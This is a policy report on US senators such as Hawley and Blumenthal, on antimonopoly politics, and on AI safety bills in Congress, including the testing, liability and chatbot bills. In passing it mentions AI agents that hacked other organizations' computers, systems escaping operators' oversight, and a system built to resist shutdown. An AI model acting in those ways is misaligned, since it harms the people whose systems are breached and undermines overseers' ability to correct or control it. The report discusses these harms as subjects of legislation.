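# Populist Senators, Antimonopoly Politics and AI Safety Bills in the US Congress

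## The senators, the two agendas and how a Senate bill moves

Since 2023, a few United States senators who built their reputations on attacking large technology companies have turned to artificial intelligence. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, published a joint outline for AI legislation in 2023. They have since sponsored bills, together or with other colleagues, that would have the federal government test the most capable AI systems, let people sue the companies that make them, and bar children from chatbots that simulate a friend or partner. None of those bills had become law by the start of December 2026, and the Congress in which the senators introduced them ends on January 3, 2027.

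The bills combine two sets of concerns that usually have separate advocates. One is about how much power AI gives companies, and whether anybody can make them pay for the damage it does. The other is about what may happen if someone misuses AI systems or nobody can control them.

### Hawley, Blumenthal and their colleagues

Before Hawley joined the Senate in 2019, he was Missouri's attorney general and opened an investigation into Google. As a senator, he has proposed narrowing online platforms' legal protection for what their users post and, in 2021, banning mergers by the largest companies. His book from that year, *The Tyranny of Big Tech*, compares today's technology firms to the railroad and oil barons of the late nineteenth century.

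He sits on the Judiciary Committee and on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, where he chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. On September 30, 2026, he held a hearing there on AI agents that had hacked into other organizations' computers. AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools and little or no human direction. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described his call for new rules as at odds with much of his party and the White House. That split was visible at the hearing, where his fellow Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst emphasized the need to keep up with China.

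MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley told the hearing he did not know whether AI threatens humanity's existence. He complained that executives say their products could get out of control and then avoid responsibility for the harm. He sees an AI agent as a product and thinks whoever makes one recklessly should be liable for the harm it causes.

Blumenthal spent twenty years as Connecticut's attorney general before he entered the Senate in 2011, and he still argues like one. He too sits on Judiciary and Homeland Security. In 2023 he chaired the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, with Hawley as its senior Republican, where the two questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. When Hawley's office announced the pair's bill on personal data and AI training in July 2025, Blumenthal asked for "rights and remedies—and legal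 tools to make them real", so that consumers would not depend on government enforcement alone. He had a similar objection to the safety pledge that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026, which President Trump called "morally binding". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports his objection that a company could choose to stop being morally bound.

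Seven other senators recur in this report. Dick Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, leads a bill on suing AI makers. He came to AI through child safety, and in January 2024 he brought the chief executives of Meta, TikTok, X, Snap and Discord to a hearing, according to the committee. He did not run for re-election in 2026. Chris Murphy, Connecticut's other Democrat, joined Hawley on a bill about hacking by AI agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that Murphy said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop AI responsibly or face prison. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who made his money in telecommunications, is the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, leads the Kids Online Safety Act with Blumenthal.

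Two more Democrats, Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren, represent Massachusetts. Markey wrote the 1998 law on children's online privacy when he was in the House. Warren proposed breaking up Amazon, Google and Facebook when she ran for president in 2019, which makes her the clearest antimonopolist of the group. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who votes with the Democrats, has gone furthest on AI itself. In September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to oversee it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

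Only some of these senators are populists in the usual sense of setting an honest people against a self-serving elite. The description fits Sanders, and it fits Hawley, whose office presented the data bill as a way for working Americans to sue Big Tech. It fits Warren and Murphy in part. It fits Warner poorly, because he does not oppose business as such. It is most doubtful for Blumenthal, who is closer to a consumer-protection prosecutor. His case against a company requires a duty, a breach and an injured customer, and does not depend on the character of the company's executives.

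Calling everyone hostile to Big Tech a populist would make the word too broad to distinguish Hawley from an ordinary regulator. The libertarian magazine Reason comes close to using the word this broadly in *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, which accuses lawmakers of both parties of hustling to regulate "their preferred villains". Not everyone who signs the bills is a populist, either. The cosponsors of Hawley's bill on chatbots and children include the Republicans Tom Cotton and Mike Lee and the Democrats Mark Kelly and Maggie Hassan.

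### Antimonopoly politics and AI safety

Antimonopoly politics is the view that concentrated private economic power is a political danger and that law should break it up or restrain it. Besides raising prices, a large enough company can buy its rivals, fund campaigns and dictate terms to everyone who depends on it. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Such harms include those from misuse, such as using a system to attack a power grid, and from loss of control, when a system acts against its operators' instructions or escapes their oversight.

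Large companies build or fund most of the most capable AI systems, so the antimonopoly and AI safety camps tend to face the same executives. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), covers both concerns in its definition of an "adverse AI incident", which includes a loss-of-control scenario and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

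Senators who agree on whom to regulate may still disagree on what the regulation is for. Suppose Congress required an outside safety audit before the release of any advanced model, and each audit cost $20 million (an invented figure). A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend a thousandth of it on an audit. A company with revenue of $40 million would spend half, and would probably give up or sell itself to a bigger one. The audits might well make AI safer by catching dangerous models, but they would also leave fewer firms to make it. This effect, where a rule protects established firms because their rivals can't afford to comply, is called entrenchment.

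Suppose instead that a court split the largest AI developer into three companies and gave each a copy of its best model. Customers would have more choice, and no single board would hold as much power. But all three companies would be selling the same model with the same faults, it would be no better tested, and competition might lead them to test less. An antimonopolist can reply that smaller companies lobby less effectively, so Congress would find it easier to regulate them later. That may be right, but the gain in safety would then come from the later regulation, which the breakup would only have made easier to pass.

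This tension already shows in real proposals. Warner's AI AGENT Act would let verified AI agents onto major online platforms. His office's outline, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), argues that this would bring competition to a market dominated by a few major players. The change would also give more agents access to more systems, and someone worried about loss of control would want to know much more about that access. Hawley has leaned toward the antimonopoly agenda when the two conflict. At the September hearing, he answered "no, no, no" to measures, supported by some AI executives, that he said would exempt their companies from antitrust law and let them collaborate.

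### From introduction to signature

A senator introduces a bill, alone or with cosponsors, and the Senate numbers bills in the order they arrive. On September 29, 2025, Durbin's liability bill, the AI LEAD Act, became S. 2937 and Hawley's testing bill became S. 2938. The Senate then refers each bill to the committee that covers its subject. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) went to Judiciary, where Durbin and Hawley both sit. S. 2938 went to Commerce, Science and Transportation. The Texas Republican Ted Cruz chairs that committee, and neither Hawley nor Blumenthal sits on it.

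Most bills stop at this point. The committee's chair decides whether a bill gets a hearing and then a markup, the meeting at which members amend it and vote on it. The chair can decline to schedule either without giving a reason. In July 2026 the bill tracker Modern Action, in *Contact Congress about S. 2938*, still listed the testing bill's referral in September 2025 as its latest action. Two months later the bill's sponsors wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

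Hawley's GUARD Act, on chatbots and children, got further. He introduced it on October 28, 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. The committee approved it on April 30, 2026, with an amendment that replaced the whole text. Hawley's office described the vote as unanimous in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). On May 11 Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chair, reported the bill to the full Senate, where it became number 406 on the legislative calendar, according to wtfvote.us' *GUARD Act*. The calendar is an undated list of bills that the Senate may take up, and the majority leader decides which of them to call.

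The quick way to get a bill off the list is for a senator to ask for unanimous consent to pass it. If nobody objects, the bill passes immediately. Durbin's DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue over sexual digital forgeries of themselves, passed the Senate this way in January 2026. A single objection blocks the request. Shortly before the recess for the midterm elections, Blumenthal tried to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, S. 1748, which the Commerce Committee had approved by voice vote on August 5, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*, Paul thinks the bill's duty of care toward minors would push platforms to restrict constitutionally protected material. His objection did not defeat the bill, but it left only the slow way to pass it.

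The slow way takes floor time and, for most legislation, 60 votes out of 100. Senators may debate without limit until three-fifths of them vote to stop, so a bill with 55 supporters can fail without a vote on the bill itself. The new Democratic majority of 56 will still be four votes short, so these sponsors look for partners in the other party. Even a bill with enough votes takes days of floor time, and the majority leader has a limited amount to allocate. On November 9, 2026, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits and the electricity costs of data centers, but it still had to work through amendments before it could vote on passage.

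The House must then pass the same text. On June 29, 2026, it voted 266 to 117 for its own children's online safety package, which left out the duty of care, and Blackburn and Blumenthal said they would not support it in that form. The two chambers settle such differences by sending amendments back and forth or by appointing a conference committee to write a compromise. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, so 60 senators might not be enough.

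Sponsors who cannot get a bill through alone sometimes attach it to one that Congress is bound to pass, most often the annual defense bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties were trying that month to use the defense bill to limit exports of AI chips.

A Congress lasts two years, and a bill that both chambers have not passed by the end lapses. When the 119th Congress closes in January 2027, the GUARD Act will lose its committee vote and its place on the calendar, and the DEFIANCE Act will lose its Senate passage unless the House acts first. A sponsor may reintroduce the same text the next day, but it gets a new number and starts again from committee referral. Durbin and Hawley have already reintroduced the STOP CSAM Act, a bill against child sexual abuse material, in this way. This time the committees will also have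 new chairs because Republicans go into the minority. Hawley will no longer chair his subcommittee, and Sanders is expected to chair Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

A bill in such a system nearly always needs sponsors from both parties, but having them is a poor predictor of success. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) lists earlier bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data that had bipartisan support but never became law.

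The table below lists the main AI bills by these senators. A dash means that press accounts of the bill don't give the number or date. The last actions for the GUARD Act and S. 2367 are as of June 2026 and come from the wtfvote.us entries on the GUARD Act and the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act*. Katie Britt's S. 2544 is a different bill that also has the short title GUARD Act.

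| Bill | Number | Sponsors | Date of introduction | Subject | Last action on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act | S. 321 | Hawley | 2025 | Separation of US and Chinese AI development | Introduction |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | S. 2367 | Hawley, Blumenthal, Welch | July 21, 2025 | Use of personal data and copyrighted works in AI training | Referral to Judiciary, July 21, 2025 |
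| AI LEAD Act | S. 2937 | Durbin, Hawley | September 29, 2025 | Liability of AI developers and deployers | Referral to Judiciary, September 29, 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | S. 2938 | Hawley, Blumenthal | September 29, 2025 | Federal testing of advanced AI systems | Referral to Commerce, September 29, 2025 |
| GUARD Act | S. 3062 | Hawley, Blumenthal and 11 others | October 28, 2025 | Chatbots and minors | Placement on Senate calendar (No. 406), May 11, 2026 |
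| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | – | Hawley, Warner, Kaine | – | Company reports on jobs lost to AI | Introduction |
| DEFIANCE Act | – | Durbin | – | Civil suits over sexual digital forgeries | Senate passage by unanimous consent, January 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | – | Sanders; Casar in the House | September 2026 | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI | Introduction in both chambers |
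| AI Agent Accountability Act | – | Hawley, Murphy | By October 1, 2026 | Liability for hacking by AI agents | Introduction |

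## Why critics of Big Tech took up AI safety

Hawley and Blumenthal had both spent years fighting social media companies before they held a hearing on AI, and they carried the same argument over. It runs roughly as follows:

- Technology companies put profit before safety when the two conflict, as social media showed.
- Those companies, or companies they fund, are building AI.
- The AI industry therefore won't regulate itself well enough.
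- Congress should therefore make safety testing compulsory and let injured people sue.

The senators rarely state this argument so neatly, but nearly all of it appears in the records of two hearings that their Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023. None of it depends on how capable AI will become or whether AI could escape human control, so someone who thinks chatbots are overrated could accept the whole argument.

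### The case, step by step

At the first hearing, on May 16, Blumenthal said that Congress had faced the same choice over social media and "failed to seize that moment". He said this had left children exposed to predators and toxic content, according to the hearing's published record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Durbin put much of the blame on Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for content that others supply. He said Congress had wanted to give a young industry breathing space, and he listed child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales among the problems that followed.

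Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified at the second hearing, on July 25, drew a different lesson from the same history. Social media algorithms were designed to maximize clicks, and they learned to do so by manipulating and polarizing people. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, in which a system pursues the goal its designers gave it and the goal turns out to be the wrong one. This is a standard worry in AI safety, which helps explain why the social media example appeals to both camps. Hawley's complaint is that companies sold their users' attention. A company with better motives might have avoided that and still run into the problem Russell describes.

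Sam Altman of OpenAI rejected the comparison with social media. He told the May hearing that a person uses ChatGPT alone and can check or discard its output. He said OpenAI had no reason to keep people hooked because it had no advertising business, and that he would have liked them to use ChatGPT less because the company was short of chips. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, replied that OpenAI was now working for Microsoft and that he did not know what Microsoft intended. Altman's objection has some merit, because the history of social media is better evidence about companies that depend on advertising than about a company that sells subscriptions.

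Much depends on whether the AI developers are the same companies as Big Tech. "It's all the same players," Hawley said in July, naming Google, Microsoft and Meta. He then questioned Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, about ownership. According to the record of the July hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Amodei agreed that press reports of a $300 million investment by Google, for at least 10 percent of Anthropic, sounded broadly correct. Hawley put Microsoft's reported stake in OpenAI at close to 49 percent.

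Amodei defended the relationship by saying that Google controlled no seats on Anthropic's board and that the relationship was mostly about hardware. Anthropic needed chips to train its models, and the investment came with a commitment to spend money on cloud computing. The point about board seats is fair, since a minority shareholder without one doesn't run a company. But the need for hardware would worry an antimonopolist more than the shares do, because a developer that can't train a model without a larger company's computers depends on that company even if it has no board seat.

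*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), traces this dependence through four layers of the industry: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. When someone asks ChatGPT for a joke, the application uses a model, GPT-4, which runs on Microsoft's cloud. The cloud runs on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the cloud layer, and a few firms dominate important parts of chip production, although the new applications that appear every day make the market look crowded.

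Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, thinks it plausible that AI could have unseated today's dominant companies, much as the shift to mobile phones threatened Facebook until Facebook bought Instagram. DeepSeek is a difficult case for this line of argument. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes DeepSeek as a small Chinese firm that matched or beat the large American companies with a fraction of their resources. If that is right, the lower layers are less of a barrier than the article suggests, at least to a firm outside the United States.

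The case against self-regulation was easier to make. Four days before the July hearing, seven AI companies had made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Blumenthal praised the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". When Blackburn asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, he said no. He said his group had spent three years negotiating with a large platform for access to its data, and the platform pulled out at the end. An official at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, told him he was about the tenth person to report the same experience.

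Marcus had told the May hearing that the large companies' preferred plan came down to "Trust us". Three years later, when the Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act, Senator Blumenthal said, "I'm done with 'trust us'," according to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*.

Blumenthal and Hawley favored different replacements for self-regulation. In July 2023 Blumenthal wanted an agency with real enforcement power, licenses for high-risk development, and outside testing. Hawley wanted people to be able to sue AI companies. He said that rights people cannot enforce in court "don't mean anything" and pointed to a bill that he and Blumenthal had introduced a few weeks earlier to keep Section 230 from protecting those companies. Their joint framework that September allowed for both approaches. In *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement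 at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, Blumenthal called the framework "a blueprint for a path forward to achieve legislation".

### Hawley's route

On April 12, 2021, Hawley introduced the Trust-Busting for the Twenty-First Century Act, which would have banned all mergers and acquisitions by companies worth more than $100 billion. The Benton Institute's *Senator Hawley Introduces The 'Trust-Busting for the Twenty-First Century Act'* gives Google's purchase of the navigation app Waze as an example of a deal that such a ban would have prevented. The bill would also have let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, designate "dominant digital firms". It covered every industry, and White & Case's *Senator Josh Hawley Joins Growing Number in Congress Proposing Sweeping Antitrust Reform* lists big banks, telecoms and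 drug companies among the targets. It also notes that Democrats had already proposed antitrust reforms, in House staff recommendations in October 2020 and a bill from Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota in February 2021.

A week later, Hawley followed with the Bust Up Big Tech Act, which targeted conflicts of interest (Amato 2021, *Senator Hawley's Antitrust Bills Take Aim At Mega-Corporations*). It would have barred companies that run a marketplace, such as Amazon, from selling their own goods there alongside those of other sellers. It would also have barred the dominant platforms from continuing to host a growing share of the internet, including their own competitors.

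Hawley's complaint in both cases was largely about speech. He attacked "woke mega-corporations" for controlling what Americans can buy, read and say (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley Introduces The ‘Trust-Busting for the Twenty-First Century Act’*, 2021). He also accused Google and Amazon of censoring opinions they disliked and shutting out competitors (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley Introduces the Bust Up Big Tech Act*). Neither complaint was about unsafe products. The merger bill attracted no cosponsors and died in the Judiciary Committee (LegiScan, *Trust-Busting for the Twenty-First Century Act*, 2021).

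*The Tyranny of Big Tech*, published the next month, set out a theory that would outlast the bills. Hawley argues that a republic depends on ordinary people governing themselves, and that a corporation too big to answer to them takes that power away. Censorship is one way a corporation can do this, and automation could be another.

Senator Josh Hawley extended his criticism of Big Tech to AI in a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in Washington on September 4, 2025. Earlier conferences had debated technology in terms of censorship, economic concentration and culture. AI became a topic "seemingly overnight", according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025). Hawley told the audience that every recent innovation from the technology industry had transferred power "from us to them". He said AI would do so again by taking people's work,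 and cited 3.5 million truck drivers and a chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years.

Most of the speech was about transhumanism, the belief that people can and should use technology to overcome human limits such as aging and death. Hawley traced it to the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley used the word "few" to argue that a project to transcend common human life has no place for common people. He said that "artificial intelligence threatens the common man's liberty", a line his office repeated in *ICYMI* (2025).

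Late in the speech, Hawley said that the government should inspect all frontier systems (the most capable general AI models at a given time) to "better understand what the tech titans plan to build and deploy". He wanted inspections because he distrusted the companies building these systems. He also proposed reserving driving for humans, giving people property rights in their data and repealing Section 230. Twenty-five days later, he and Blumenthal introduced the testing bill. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Hawley's office, quotes both senators. Hawley justified the bill on grounds of national security, civil liberties and labor protections, and Blumenthal complained that companies rushed untested products to market. Neither statement mentions loss of control, although the bill does.

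James Pethokoukis's pro-technology newsletter Faster, Please! interpreted Hawley as saying that AI is mostly a transhumanist plot to displace workers. That is a little unfair. Hawley did attribute transhumanism to "untold numbers" of technologists, and he warned of genetically modified humans ruling over the rest, though nothing in his bills comes close to addressing that. But he also said that AI was serving transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe", so his argument about jobs and power doesn't depend on anyone in Silicon Valley being a transhumanist.

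He has kept making this case to the part of the right that is most open to it. In 2026 he gave the opening speech at the gala of American Compass, a populist think tank with close ties to Vice President JD Vance, and told about 500 guests that the country should use its founding principles to settle the questions AI raises.

### Blumenthal's route, and the rest of the left's

Blumenthal came to AI safety by a less philosophical route. In August 2021 he introduced the Open App Markets Act with Blackburn and Klobuchar. Apple and Google control the stores where most people get their phone apps, and the bill would have stopped them from forcing developers to use their payment systems and let people install apps from elsewhere. In February 2022 the Judiciary Committee approved it 20 to 2, but the full Senate never voted on it. Also that month, he and Blackburn introduced the first version of the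 Kids Online Safety Act. It passed the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it.

His AI work grew mostly out of the children's bill, which dealt with what a product does to its users, and less out of the app-store bill, which dealt with market power. At the GUARD Act markup he talked about parents whose children had died and said little about the size of the companies.

Murphy had also worked on children and social media. In April 2023 he joined two Republicans and a fellow Democrat on a bill to keep children under 13 off the platforms. Sanders had to change the least, because he has argued for decades that a few very rich people hold too much power, and he now says the same about the owners of AI companies.

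Narechania and Sitaraman make the left's case in a law review article. Their "antimonopoly tools" go well beyond antitrust law. The government could keep cloud companies out of neighboring businesses, require them to serve all customers on equal terms, or build public computing. The first idea is close to the Bust Up Big Tech Act, a bill against "woke" corporations that would have stopped the owner of a platform from competing on it.

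The professors also reject the advice to wait until the technology settles. Models change quickly, they say, but the industry's structure is fairly stable, and delay gives companies time to gain more economic and political power. They expect rules set in advance to work better than enforcement after harm occurs, which puts them closer to Blumenthal's agency than to Hawley's lawsuits.

The antimonopoly case for regulating AI only partly overlaps with concerns about safety. *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania 2023), an earlier and shorter version of the article, warns that monopoly can harm users and threaten national security. The full article adds inequality and damage to democracy, and suggests that market structure may be partly to blame for bias and invasions of privacy. The link to privacy is plausible, since a company has little reason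 to respect the privacy of customers who can't leave. Market structure is a much less plausible cause of loss of control, because a small firm in a competitive market could also build a system it can't control.

*Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest*, from the antimonopoly group Open Markets Institute, has a similar emphasis. It lists surveillance, manipulation, damage to journalism, lost jobs and the capture of public infrastructure as risks of concentrated AI. It counts Anthropic and OpenAI as powerful corporations alongside Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, so its argument does not depend on showing that the older companies fund the newer ones.

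### What the senators took from the 2023 hearings

Blumenthal opened the May hearing by playing an introduction written by ChatGPT and read by a clone of his voice, made with software trained on his floor speeches. When the questions started, he quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman also talked about jobs, until Marcus remarked that jobs were not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

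When Blumenthal opened the July hearing ten weeks later, his focus had shifted to autonomous, self-replicating AI, pandemic viruses and a system programmed to resist being turned off. He had read the witnesses' written testimony, which was alarming, and he wanted the new agency to pay for research into countermeasures. At the hearing, Amodei said that existing AI tools could already supply some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably, and might supply all of them in two to three years. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, warned of losing control of superhuman systems and asked for licenses, independent audits and the kind of countermeasures Blumenthal had described.

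Hawley heard the same testimony but worried most about corporate control of AI. In May he had asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread power widely, or the atom bomb. His questions then focused on whether companies and campaigns could use language models to predict and steer voters. In July, minutes after Blumenthal's opening, he said "the true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations control AI and are "basically governments unto themselves".

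Hawley's exchange with Amodei shows the difference. Amodei explained that Anthropic trains its model to follow a written set of principles, and Hawley asked whether one of them was not to help massive companies make a profit. He had a serious point, even if the question sounds like a jibe, because what counts as ethical will depend on who controls the technology. Amodei was explaining how to make a system obey principles, which a company could do completely without easing Hawley's concern about who writes them.

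The other senators drew more practical lessons. Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Lindsey Graham of South Carolina got Altman to agree that an agency should issue licenses and be able to take them away. Graham also compared AI to a ladder, noting that a customer can sue the maker if a ladder fails.

The two senators' offices emphasized different parts of the July hearing. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office, emphasizes Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and the offshoring of jobs. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, leads with his warning to beware of what AI will do "if we don't do something to control it". People already worried about extinction were pleasantly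 surprised by the hearing. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) commends witnesses and senators for their substantive discussion of existential risk. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was meant to be a handful of quotations on the subject but grew because there were so many.

### Does the argument hold up?

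It seems odd to accuse AI companies of putting profit before safety when they are asking for safety rules. In May 2023, Altman proposed licensing and testing for models above a certain capability level. In July, Amodei said that new models should have to pass rigorous tests before release.

A company may want to be careful but be unable to do so alone, because a less careful rival would take its customers. Marcus said in May that competition over search with Microsoft, which was using OpenAI's technology, had pushed Google's parent, Alphabet, to rush out products and give safety less weight. On this account, the first step of the senators' argument becomes a milder claim about competitive pressure, which does not require anyone to be greedy. The conclusion is also stronger, since Amodei himself told the senators that "private action is not enough".

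Hawley also has reason to look at which rules the companies want. MeriTalk reported that by September 2026 some executives were asking for a role in writing the regulations, a request Hawley rejected. The largest companies could use that role to write rules that entrench them. At the GUARD Act markup, Blumenthal predicted that the companies would send "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" to fight the bill, whatever they said in public. That may well be true, but confirming it would require lobbying records.

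If competitive pressure makes AI companies less careful, breaking them up could make the problem worse by creating more rivals. Concentration may also make the companies easier to regulate. Altman told the May hearing that oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023). In July, Bengio wanted governments to stop further public releases of large trained models, and thought they could do it because so few companies were able to make them. His proposal would be much harder to carry out if antitrust policy produced many more such companies.

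An antimonopolist can answer that a small number of companies is easy to supervise only while the government is stronger than they are. This was what Hawley meant by corporations that are governments unto themselves. Narechania and Sitaraman also recommend tools that go beyond creating more rivals, and a utility with strict obligations doesn't have to race anyone. These answers are reasonable, but they don't justify relying on competition alone. The objection applies more strongly to Hawley's 2021 bills, which would have separated companies and increased their number, than to the AI bills, which would put every covered developer under the same duties however many there are.

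Another suspicion is that AI safety is just a new way to attack companies these critics already opposed. In the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Watchdog Blasts Hawley's Arbitrary Antitrust Overhaul* (2021), Patrick Hedger of the free-market group accused Hawley of using "grievance politics" against technology companies to win support on the right for changing antitrust law. The record since then gives the charge some support. Hawley's complaints have changed from censorship in 2021 to transhumanism and lost jobs in 2025 and hacking by AI agents in 2026, but his targets have largely been the same.

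But Big Tech, his old enemy, has become an ally of Hawley's own party. WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* points out that on the day Hawley attacked the AI companies at the conference, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat beside President Trump at an event a short distance away. A Republican who only wanted an easy target would have done better to choose another. Even a bill with a bad motive can be good, since tests that catch a dangerous model do so whatever the sponsor thinks of Zuckerberg. Motive matters more when safety conflicts with hostility to the companies, as it would if allowing rival developers to cooperate made their systems safer. In September 2026 Hawley flatly refused to allow such cooperation, which suggests he would choose hostility to the companies over safety.

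That hearing also shows that Hawley's case depends little on predictions about AI. He admitted that he did not know whether AI threatens humanity's existence, and he was annoyed by "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". His rule that reckless makers should pay applies whether the chance of human extinction is one in ten or zero.

Because Hawley's position doesn't depend on forecasts of catastrophe, new evidence that AI will never threaten humanity would barely affect it, though it would weaken the case that Bengio and Russell brought to the Senate. But his position is weakest on the harms that most concern AI safety advocates. The prospect of paying damages can make a company more careful to avoid crashing a bank, but it does much less to prevent a catastrophe that would leave nobody to sue or bankrupt the company many times over, since the company can't lose more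 than it has. To prevent harm on that scale, the government has to act before a company releases its AI, and the reasons for doing so come from the forecasts that Hawley declines to make.

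## Government testing before release: the AI Risk Evaluation Act

The framework that Blumenthal and Hawley announced on September 8, 2023 would have required developers of powerful AI systems to hold a license. According to the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a company would need to manage risks, test its models before deployment, govern its data and report adverse incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants and might share its enforcement powers with state attorneys general.

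Four days later, three witnesses discussed the framework before the senators' subcommittee. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called it a "strong and positive" step, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023). William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, agreed that nobody should release a model before it is safe, but he dismissed uncontrollable general AI as "science fiction". Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, called audits, assessments and certifications half-measures that let lawmakers believe they have done enough. He wanted Congress to ask whether some AI systems should exist at all.

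Licensing is also difficult in practice because the agency has to know what a company must do to deserve a license. CSET, a Georgetown University research center on security and emerging technology, responded to the framework by pointing out that someone would need to define safety, responsibility and harm.

Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023. The testing bill took two years. S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would set up a seven-year testing program in the Department of Energy and have the energy secretary recommend licensing requirements to Congress. It would not require a license or create an independent body. In effect, the senators postponed CSET's problem of deciding what a license should require until the government had tested enough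 models to know.

S. 2938 also covers less than the framework did. It drops facial recognition and the duty to report incidents, and GPT-4, which the framework used as an example, falls below its threshold. The right to sue moved to other bills. But S. 2938 adds loss of control, which none of the framework's five headings dealt with, and puts it first in the list of incidents that testers would look for.

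### What the bill requires

S. 2938 applies to any AI system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. This cut-off is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the main attraction of such a threshold is that computation is easier to observe than capability. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, but finding out how dangerous a model is requires the tests that the bill would set up.

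The duties fall on anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. That includes a company that takes steps to start a training run, and one that heavily retrains somebody else's published model. The bill makes no allowance for the fact that the second company may never have seen the original training data.

Each of these developers would have to take part in the Energy Department's program and hand over, on request, whatever the secretary needs to carry it out. This may include the system's code, training data, design details and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model.

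A developer that failed in either duty could not deploy the system. Deployment would cover releasing it, selling it, publishing it as an open-source model or otherwise giving access to it outside the developer's custody. A developer that broke any of these rules would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. The fine would apply to a developer that refused to cooperate even if it released nothing.

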